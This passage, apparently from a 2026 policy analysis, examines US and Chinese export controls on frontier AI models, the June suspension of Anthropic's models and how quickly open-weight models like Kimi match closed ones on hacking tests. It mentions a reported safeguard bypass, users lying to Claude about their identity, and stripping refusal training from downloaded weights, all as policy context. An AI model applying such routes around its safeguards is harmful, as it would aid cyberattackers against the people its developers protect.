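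For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the *deemed export* rule. If an American company shows controlled blueprints to a Canadian engineer in Boston, the law can treat that as sending the blueprints to Canada. The rule applies only if the company "releases" controlled technology or source code to the engineer.

The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when an item might go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that public evidence supports this concern, given what the models can do. But they find no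 precedent for using section 744.22(b) as the letter did, to require Anthropic to get a licence before serving any foreign person in any country, whatever the purpose.

The next difficulty is the word "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not name that item. Even if a model qualifies as technology, the government has to show that Anthropic releases it when a customer asks a question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch", since the customer never sees the weights, the design or the code. The bureau's guidance supports that view. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology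 does not count as a release.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau authority over remote access to controlled items. Critics of the June order take this as a sign that the bureau lacked that authority. The vote is fairly good evidence that members believed so, though legislators also pass bills to remove doubts about powers an agency may already have.

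The government could argue that using a model lets people copy it. In *distillation*, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code a programmer wrote from the object code a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers probably don't count as a release just because someone could use them for distillation. The comparison is most convincing for foreigners inside the United States, because the exception it relies on covers only deemed exports, not shipments abroad.

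Rozenshtein describes a more promising theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's answer rather than the model itself. Suppose a model gives a foreign customer the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool. The customer has received something, which resolves the problem of release, and the theory fits what officials feared. But nearly all of Fable's answers are about things like spreadsheets and holiday plans, so the theory justifies a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters cannot separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether they could. The letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

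### The case for acting anyway

The decision may be sensible even if its legal basis is weak. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as advanced models. It would be strange if the law covered the design of a hacking tool but not a service that writes one on request.

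The government's best argument, though, is that export controls can take effect quickly. The June letter shut the models down within hours, whereas a law that takes effect in 18 months is useless if a foreign intelligence service can get around the safeguards tonight. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, which leaves officials with "ad hoc legal contortions". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) oppose the controls in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, but they grant that a model like Mythos with failed safeguards could give an attacker real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems.

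Acting quickly made the government less accountable. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, objects that the administration used its least accountable tool ten days after choosing a voluntary framework. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his legal authority, the technical evaluations and the criteria behind the decision, as Rep. Sam Liccardo's office announced in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). With a published test, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and it would have been easier to tell whether the government treats all companies alike.

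The shutdown also hurt defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift it. A researcher who had reviewed the reported bypass told the R Street Institute that the people behind it were asking what ordinary defenders would ask, and called the order an "own goal". Any harm to attackers is harder to identify. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do everything in the demonstration, an attacker could have switched to that model.

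Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate how many engineers such a ban locks out. They write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that it locks out most of the laboratories' engineers. But the rules do not treat citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign, wherever they were born, so the share locked out is lower. It may still be large enough to slow a company down, and the engineers the order excluded might have been among those best able to repair the safeguards. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's staff only after two weeks.

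### The Legion lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company makes litigation software, had built its platform around Fable 5, and employs people in Canada. It mainly argues that the order goes beyond what the export control statute allows. The emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions also protects "informational materials" such as books and films, and the company argues that these include Fable and its answers.

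The court does not appear to have issued a public ruling in the case. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and American courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists. Legion could answer that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back, and courts sometimes hear a case when the government could easily repeat what it did. Until a court decides, it remains unsettled whether using a model counts as an export. The next company to receive such a letter will probably obey it, because testing the law means risking prosecution.

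### What allies learned

The order made no exception for allies, and losing the models set back their cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue more broadly that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, because defenders increasingly need them to find and repair flaws in time. The United States has now shown that it can revoke that access within hours. If a country lost access, attackers would still keep most of their AI tools, since they can use downloadable models or commercial accounts under false names.

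Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis afterward. Even Europe, an ally, built its own system, as did China, and Russia revived an older one. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

Few countries could do the same with AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the normal size for training a leading model in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars. Such a cluster draws 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. A satellite system works for many years after launch, but a country that matched today's best model would have to pay several times as much to match next year's.

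They recommend cheaper forms of independence:

- Important organisations should have at least two suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, and a downloadable model stored at home with the hardware to run it.
- They should regularly practise switching to that fallback.
- Governments should negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria, advance notice and exceptions for allies.
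- Small countries should share computing facilities and pay to train and keep skilled people.

The advice to use suppliers from different countries matters because one government could cut off two suppliers at once. Suppose each supplier has a one in ten chance of cutting a hospital off in a given year. If those risks are independent, the chance of losing both in that year is one in a hundred. If both suppliers are American and the danger is a US government order, the chance could be close to one in ten. But the other main producer is China, and few Western governments would want a Chinese company's model examining the weaknesses in their power grid. For them, the stored fallback is probably worth more than a second supplier.

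Woodward and Rogoyski accept that such controls may always fail in the end, but reply that failure can take years and that a country without access suffers in the meantime. Hacking skill might also level off, which would make an older model good enough. They thought it unwise to plan on this, and the Astra results since then suggest they were right. The June episode lasted under three weeks and could be dismissed as an aberration, but they think governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. Lutnick's conditions support that prediction, though they are only one case.

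Their argument is weaker on how much allies lost. They concede that money spent on ordinary security currently buys more protection than money spent on training models. A hospital that installs 100 fixes a month would have lost little from 18 days without Fable. Software makers and national security agencies would have lost much more, and their losses would grow in a longer shutdown or one during a wave of attacks.

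Critics also predicted that customers would leave American suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese company Z.ai released a downloadable model the day after the order and advertised that no border could limit its use. Training a model takes longer than a day, so Z.ai evidently used the order to market a model it had already built. CEPA, a research organisation that focuses on Europe and the United States, writes that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. That would be a sensible reaction, but only figures on contracts would show how many have switched.

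### Rented chips

In November the US government returned to hardware controls with a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that aims to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on chip sales. The rule took effect on the 19th. Oddly, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

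Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, including when a data centre changes customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American-owned.

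This avoids the legal problem of the June order. The bureau does not have to argue that renting a chip is an export, because its licence requirement applies to the movement of the physical chip and depends on how the buyer will use it. The rule's legal basis is less certain where it addresses services that data centres were already providing, and Morrison Foerster considers that part open to challenge.

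"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip scores roughly 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s in one data centre or a linked group. Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would need about eleven years to perform the 10^26 training operations that defined an advanced model under the abandoned rule on weights. Running a finished model takes far less computing power. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for Kimi K3, so a Chinese company could rent enough to run several copies without passing the limit.

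The rule could therefore seriously hinder Chinese companies that want to train large models abroad, but not a group that wants to use an existing model for hacking. It also works only if the seller or data centre knows who the customer is. Resellers have already hidden the users of Claude from Anthropic, and they could try the same with rented chips. The rule also formally removed the unused control on model weights, the files whose theft would matter most, so the United States now has no specific export classification for them.

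### China's draft

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

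The Chinese draft would restrict the transfer of models but not their use over the internet. This is almost the opposite of Lutnick's letter, which restricted foreigners' use of models whose weights never left Anthropic's control. The Chinese approach makes sense if the main goal is to keep valuable technology under Chinese control while Chinese companies continue selling to the world. The draft would do little to stop a foreign criminal from misusing a Chinese chatbot.

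China also regulates AI models under rules that do not depend on export law. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering it to the Chinese public, and more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The regulator can suspend a service after release. But officials wrote these rules largely with content in mind, so the rules might not cover a sudden gain in hacking skill.

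Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries which rely on downloadable Chinese models in case Washington restricts access could lose future versions if Beijing changes its mind. That could happen under the draft, because officials could still refuse a license even under its simplified process. A refusal would not affect copies those countries had already stored at home.

### When the danger appears after the launch

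Suppose a model has been on sale for two months when a tester discovers that, with a better harness, it can reliably break into well-defended networks. The controls would differ greatly in what they could do in the following week.

| Control | Possible effect within a week | Who would still have the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales | None | Every current user |
| November rule on rented chips | None | Every current user |
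| Control on weights | Stops the developer from sending new copies abroad | Everyone who uses the model over the internet |
| A directive like that of June 2026 | Cuts off foreign users, or everyone if the developer cannot tell them apart | Possibly users in the developer's own country |
| China's draft rules | Could stop new overseas installations of a restricted model | Foreign users of Chinese websites and apps, and anyone with a copy |

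Only a directive like June's could contain the capability in time, and even that could not retrieve exploits users had already built. A directive would also depend on officials noticing the change. In June they acted because someone reported a bypass, not because a test had revealed a new ability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, apparently without any licence requirement, despite the model's Critical rating.

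Chip controls may still matter before such a model exists. If they delay a rival developer by a year, they delay every capability its models would have had. This helps when jumps are hard to foresee, because the government does not need to know which capability will appear. However, the controls delay only developers in the restricted countries, and the jumps of 2026 all came first in American models.

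Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The spies of 2025 lied to Claude about who they were, and someone prepared to do that can lie about a passport or use a stolen American account. An American criminal could pass a nationality check without lying. The June order stopped such people only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality and had to disconnect them all. If developers start checking nationality to comply with the next order, that order will do less damage to American businesses but will leave the model available to every criminal with an American account. Export law does not give the government the power to restrict a dangerous capability to vetted users at home as well as abroad.

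## How long do limits last once open-weight models catch up?

Filters, vetting and export directives lose much of their effect once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because anyone refused access to the restricted model can download the open one. How long these limits stay useful therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones.

### Why a release is permanent

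Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a complete working copy and can share it, so the developer can't recall copies after release. The download doesn't include the developer's filters and monitoring. Refusal training is part of the weights, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people who have the weights can often remove it easily.

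A developer can also try to leave the dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general coding. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as often as that version but still did better than K3. This suggests that much of a model's hacking skill comes from general coding ability, which Moonshot's customers want.

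Leaving a skill out of a model does not limit it permanently either. Users can add harmful abilities after downloading the model, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University.

### Kimi K3 in July

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, assessed Kimi K3 before its weights came out. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and updated them in August. The comparison below includes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June, and an average ExploitBench score that The Decoder reported for the leading American models.

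| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 flaws | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completions of The Last Ones in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 could not build a single full exploit for Chrome's V8 engine, but it once took over all of The Last Ones, a simulated company network with weak defences and a planted attack route. An open-weight model can be far behind on the hardest skill and still threaten a badly maintained network.

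The testers ran the American models with safeguards off. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers ran only some of their usual tests on it, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by a second tester, Irregular, found that the model was much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models but had no verified successes on FrontierCyber, the company's suite of real products.

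How far Kimi K3 lags depends on the measure. It completed 17 steps on The Last Ones, slightly more than the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged, which puts it about five months behind. On ExploitBench, it scored close to the 34% of GPT-5.5, which is only about three months older. But GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution on two flaws with OpenAI's harness, so Kimi K3 had not caught up with it on the most serious kind of exploit.

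The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 may have done so poorly at exploits because it was distilled from other companies' models. If so, restricting the best models also slows their imitators, because a model that refuses to build exploits gives them few examples to copy. Nobody outside Moonshot can check how much of Kimi K3's training came from other models.

In July, AISI published its own estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, before it had tested Kimi K3 in the same way. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

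Open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. At those prices, an attacker could make more than forty attempts with V4-Pro for the cost of one with Opus 4.5, and so may accept an older or less reliable model.

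AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

AISI found that an open-weight model had reached the level of Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's newer cyber ranges (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 8 December 2026).

Two of the ranges were new variants of a small company network called Doing Life, with a 23-step attack chain. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the basic version, every machine has real-time antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and traffic is cryptographically signed. The advanced version also has patched machines and accounts with fewer privileges. The third range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route.

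| Range | Where the attack starts | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside the network | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside, with one deliberately vulnerable website | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Inside, with no login details | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

A difference of one success in ten attempts is almost no evidence of which model is better. Average progress is more informative, and it was also nearly equal on the basic range, at 20 steps for Kimi and 19 for Mythos. On the advanced range, Mythos reached step 21 in its best attempt.

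AISI did not test exploit building, where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind, so K3.1 Pro may not match Mythos 5 there. Like AISI's earlier ranges, the test networks had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. They also had no cloud services.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful Kimi run cost about $42 and that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, each success would cost about $140 in total on the basic range and $420 on the advanced one. Failed runs may cost more, because a run that never reaches the goal can use its whole budget of 200 million tokens, but a criminal gang could still easily afford the total.

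AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, but it ran Kimi as released, and Kimi refused nothing. A criminal without vetted access can't get the unrestricted Mythos 5, so Kimi may already be more useful to them than a stronger closed model whose filters work.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro about four and a half months later, on 23 October, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The lag to the planned weights release is just under five months, which is the better measure of how long limits last because Moonshot can still block users until the weights are out. The comparison also suggests that open-weight models repeated much of the spring's jump on about the usual schedule.

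Moonshot AI achieved this without training a new model from scratch. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computing power used for later training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. Moonshot says it had removed the cyber exercises from that training. An open-weight model can therefore improve a great deal within a few months of its first release.

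The newest closed models are still ahead. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 managed it in twelve attempts. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 3 September, would arrive between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models at some point in 2027. Both forecasts could be too early if Astra's result depends on something that Chinese developers find harder to reproduce than the gains of the spring.

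### How much a harness can add

The tests compare models in similar harnesses, but attackers can build better harnesses. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that a good harness can give a freely available model some of the ability that access restrictions are meant to withhold. In their experiment, a system built around a very small open-weight model found all nine flaws they planted in a program of about 550 lines. Without the hand-built parts of the system, the same model could not trigger any of them.

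This is good evidence that a model's test score can include work done by the software around it, but much weaker evidence that restrictions are useless. Conventional security tools did most of the work, and anyone who downloaded the small model alone would have found almost nothing. Riegler and colleagues had also improved their system over several versions against the same nine flaws, and they do not treat the nine out of nine as an estimate of what it would find in other software.

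The AgentFlow project is closer to the real concern. It used an open-weight model and an automated search for better harnesses to find ten zero-days in a widely used browser, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. But the search took 192 graphics processors seven days, so a state could repeat it much more easily than a petty criminal.

Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions delay attackers, and that the typical attacker lacks the expertise to build a harness. But they argue that states and organised criminals already have that expertise, and that others can copy a harness once someone publishes it. AISI says it made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested in July, so a well-funded group may face a shorter lag than AISI measured. But a better harness also helps people with access to restricted models, so it does not necessarily close the gap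 between them and everyone else.

### What a few months are worth

Five months is long enough to fix a lot of software. At their current pace, Microsoft could issue five monthly updates in that time and Mozilla about twenty weekly ones. A company that uses the best closed model to find flaws, and whose customers get automatic updates, can fix most of those flaws before an equally capable open-weight model appears.

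The hospital that can install only 100 of the 300 fixes published each month gains much less from a delay. In five months, it would install 500 fixes while software makers published 1,500, so its backlog would grow by 1,000. A longer delay would help only if the hospital used it to hire staff, replace old machines or disconnect them from the internet.

Five months is probably too short to build new defences in biology. The first Covid-19 vaccines took more than twice as long to reach approval. DNA screening rules, early-warning systems and spare vaccine capacity all require money and political agreement, and most would need to exist before the dangerous model does.

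AISI's estimate covers only cyber abilities, and the lag may be shorter in biology. Zhang reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open-weight models did about as well. This suggests that limiting only closed models might provide hardly any extra time in biology. It does not show that gpt-oss was dangerous in a laboratory, since beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues gained so little from models with good written scores.

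### The case for strong open-weight models

Open-weight models give defenders some of the same advantages they give attackers. Moonshot argues that such models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The company that makes the architects' booking page was too small for Project Glasswing, but it could use K3.1 Pro to look for the flaw without asking Anthropic's permission. It would probably rent the model from a hosting company, because few small firms own the hardware to run it.

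A hospital that does run a model on its own machines can search its systems for weaknesses without sending patient data or a list of those weaknesses to anyone else. It also knows that the developer will not alter or withdraw the model. Governments can use such a model as the stored fallback recommended by Woodward and Rogoyski, who consider it both more capable and more exposed to politics than people assume.

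Some safety research also needs direct access to the weights. AISI's Model Transparency team, for example, depends on open-weight models for part of its work. A ban on releasing them would make it harder for outsiders to understand how models work and leave more of that research to the companies that build them.

Critics doubt that wide access helps both sides equally. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders must protect every entry point and cannot yet fully trust AI tools in important systems. Saxe's point that defenders outnumber attackers only partly answers this. The benefits of openness are also strongest for models that are good at ordinary coding and research, and a developer can provide those benefits without publishing its most capable hacking model.

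Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro meets that standard because the Astra models are better. But the standard allows an open-weight model to have any ability that a closed model already has, even if the closed model's developer carefully restricts access. If every open-weight developer followed it, people would still be able to download models with dangerous abilities a few months after those abilities first appeared.

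### Testing before release

Riegler and colleagues want thorough testing before developers publish weights, because a release is permanent. This testing would include attempts to draw out abilities that ordinary use would not reveal. They also want developers to describe the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, publish the test conditions, and let independent testers try better harnesses.

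Zhang thinks developers should also state which attackers they have in mind before they begin. The proposal describes an attacker by six attributes:

- technical skill
- knowledge of the field
- organisation
- equipment and infrastructure
- money
- time

A model that adds nothing for a student with a laptop and a free weekend may still help a trained group with a year to work. If a developer tests only whether the model helps the student and then announces that it is safe, readers cannot tell that the developer never considered the group. Fixing the assumptions about the attacker before testing also makes it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

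Even a good test cannot prove that a model is safe, because someone may later find a better way to use it. Developers still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and Zhang leaves that decision to others.

Moonshot tends to sell access to a model before publishing its weights, and the period in between is a natural time to test. For both Kimi models, that period was less than two weeks. The testing bodies published their first assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its planned weight release, but AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro more than a month after the planned date. Moonshot could hold back the weights until an independent tester had finished, which would mean a few weeks' delay for users who want their own copy.

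No such rule applies to Moonshot now. Britain and the United States can publish assessments but cannot make a Chinese company wait for them, and China's draft export controls would require only a simplified licensing process for new open-source releases. Voluntary restraint is also less reliable when several companies can build similar models. If five developers each had an 80% chance of withholding a dangerous model and decided independently, the chance that all five would withhold it would be only about 33%.
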